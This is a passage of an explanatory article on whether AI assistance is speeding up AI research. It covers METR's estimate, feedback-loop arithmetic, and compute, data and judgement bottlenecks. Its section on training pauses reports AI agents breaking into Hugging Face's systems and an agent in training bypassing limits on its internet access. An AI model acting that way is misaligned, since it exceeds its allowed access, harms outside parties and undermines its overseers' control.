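The September calibration would predict roughly a doubled pace. Suppose that growth in compute and staff alone would raise a company's ECI score by 10 points a year, and that the research loop has a strength of 0.5. Total progress then settles at 20 points a year, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. A strength of 0.56 would make progress about 2.3 times as fast as without the loop. By this formula, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to strengths of 0.23 to 0.67, if AI caused the whole acceleration and the pace has finished adjusting.

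However, the pace may still be adjusting. If the loop's strength were above one, the pace would also double at some point and then keep rising. A single estimate of the current speed can't distinguish the two cases, but they would look different over the next year or two if compute and staff grow at their usual rates, because the pace would keep rising only if the strength were above one.

Cotra (2026) takes the more alarming view in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Capabilities depend on both algorithms and training compute, so she reasons that if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and if their work and the experiments matter equally, that speedup requires four to nine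 times as much research labour. She raises her estimate to about ten times because ideas get harder to find.

She finds it striking that Anthropic's staff report a roughly twelvefold uplift from the best internal model. But the figure comes from informal Slack polls, which METR treats as very weak evidence. Her own estimate could also easily be too high or too low. A twelvefold uplift would reach the threshold in the calibration only if the internal model scored no higher than Opus 4.8. If it scored 10 points higher, the loop strength would be about 0.6.

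Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But by her own argument, the uplift from AI has to keep rising just to hold progress at twice its old speed, because ideas get harder to find and the number of human researchers grows no faster than before. Whether AI improves fast enough to do more than that depends on the strength of the loop.

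In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer thezvi criticises forecasters for being surprised by METR's result, and notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anyone who looked only at released models could reasonably have concluded that the pace had hardly changed since 2025, apart from a jump with the Mythos models.

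### Progress on tasks that are easy to grade

METR's estimate applies to "well-specified tasks", which have clear answers that a computer can check. Such tasks mostly require the narrow capabilities that drive the research loop, so the estimate is weak evidence about broad ones, such as managing a building site.

Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, but that it could lead to a broader one. For example, a system optimized only to raise benchmark scores might discover a method that lets models learn new work from a few examples, which would help with almost everything. METR says its index could exaggerate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check, but could understate future progress if AI automates more of the research.

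### Compute, data and judgement as brakes

Experimental compute is the natural brake that economists have studied most closely. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of it. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how research compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to salaries.

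Whitfill and Wu's first estimate puts the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute at 2.58, which would let AI researchers make up for scarce compute. But a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the latest model. Those models have grown so fast that the price of such an experiment has risen faster than salaries, even though compute has become cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, the estimate dropped to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. In that case, they conclude, compute would stop an explosion unless ideas became so much easier to find that human researchers could have caused one on their own.

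The data can't show which estimate is right. Companies don't publish how much compute they use for experiments, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs, a ratio of nine to one. Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed over time.

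METR's result is evidence against an elasticity near zero. If experiments strictly limited progress, AI assistance could hardly have doubled the pace, unless Anthropic also expanded its experiments unusually fast or AI helped it learn more from each one. METR is confident only that growth in *training* compute did not speed up.

Some algorithmic improvements also work only in large training runs. Hans Gundlach and others found that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. An automated laboratory might therefore have to wait for a bigger data centre to benefit from the algorithms it invents. If data-centre construction stalled and algorithms improved only at the small-scale rate, the return to research in the calibration would fall from 1 to about 0.4, and the loop strength from 0.56 to about 0.2.

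This brake may be weaker than it looks. Companies have been building ever larger models, so their researchers have had little reason to look for methods that suit a fixed amount of compute. If compute stopped growing, they might find more such methods. Cunningham and colleagues mention this possibility, but nobody has been able to test it while the largest companies keep buying chips.

Researchers also disagree about how much algorithmic progress comes from better data. Beren Millidge argues that most of it does, through steps such as filtering out poor text or paying experts to write examples. Filtering seems to give a one-time gain, but AI might help produce far more training exercises. Ho and others think that most algorithmic progress comes from making better use of the same data, in which case a data shortage would matter less.

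The last of these brakes is human judgement about which problems to work on and which results to believe. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which specialists rated AI research ideas highly compared with people's, and another that found weaknesses in both the taste and the execution of AI researchers. An Anthropic study described in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* suggests people's attention is already scarce. In August the company's interactive agents worked six times as many hours as the employees who directed them, but the agents spent about 80% of each session waiting for human input.

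On those figures, the agent works for 12 minutes of an hour-long session. Making it infinitely fast would save those 12 minutes, while halving the 48 minutes of waiting would save 24. Better models would therefore help most by needing fewer instructions. Setting up and directing AI rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, so supervision may be growing.

METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion, because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted the analysis of those obstacles, so outsiders can't tell which ones METR examined most closely.

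### Training pauses as deliberate brakes

In 2026 AI companies also deliberately paused some of their work. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

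OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training bypassed restrictions on its internet access. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company stopped other training of its most capable models and stopped using them with tools, which let an AI system run code and search files. If the pause covered OpenAI's own researchers, it would have directly affected the research loop by taking away their best automated assistants. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

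Days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Withholding a model from customers slows the investment loop by delaying revenue. It slows the research loop much less, because the company can keep using the model itself, and the speed-up at Anthropic came largely from models it had not released.

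The pauses did not visibly slow progress at Anthropic. The Indian Express reports that the company completed training runs for new internal models in July, in August to September and in September to October, a period that includes its own suspension. METR's figure of 1.9 times includes newer, unreleased models. Progress might have been faster without the suspension, but METR didn't estimate by how much, and its assessment doesn't cover OpenAI, whose pauses were broader.

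Short pauses can't offset much of a doubling in a company's rate of progress. A two-week pause takes up about 4% of a year, and the company recovers some of the lost progress afterwards, because researchers keep developing ideas and new chips keep arriving while training is stopped. The company would have to stop completely for six months of every year to return to its old average speed.

A company would also find it hard to slow down alone while its rivals continue. During METR's assessment, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed. When METR finished its work at the end of October, Anthropic's models were still improving about twice as fast as before.
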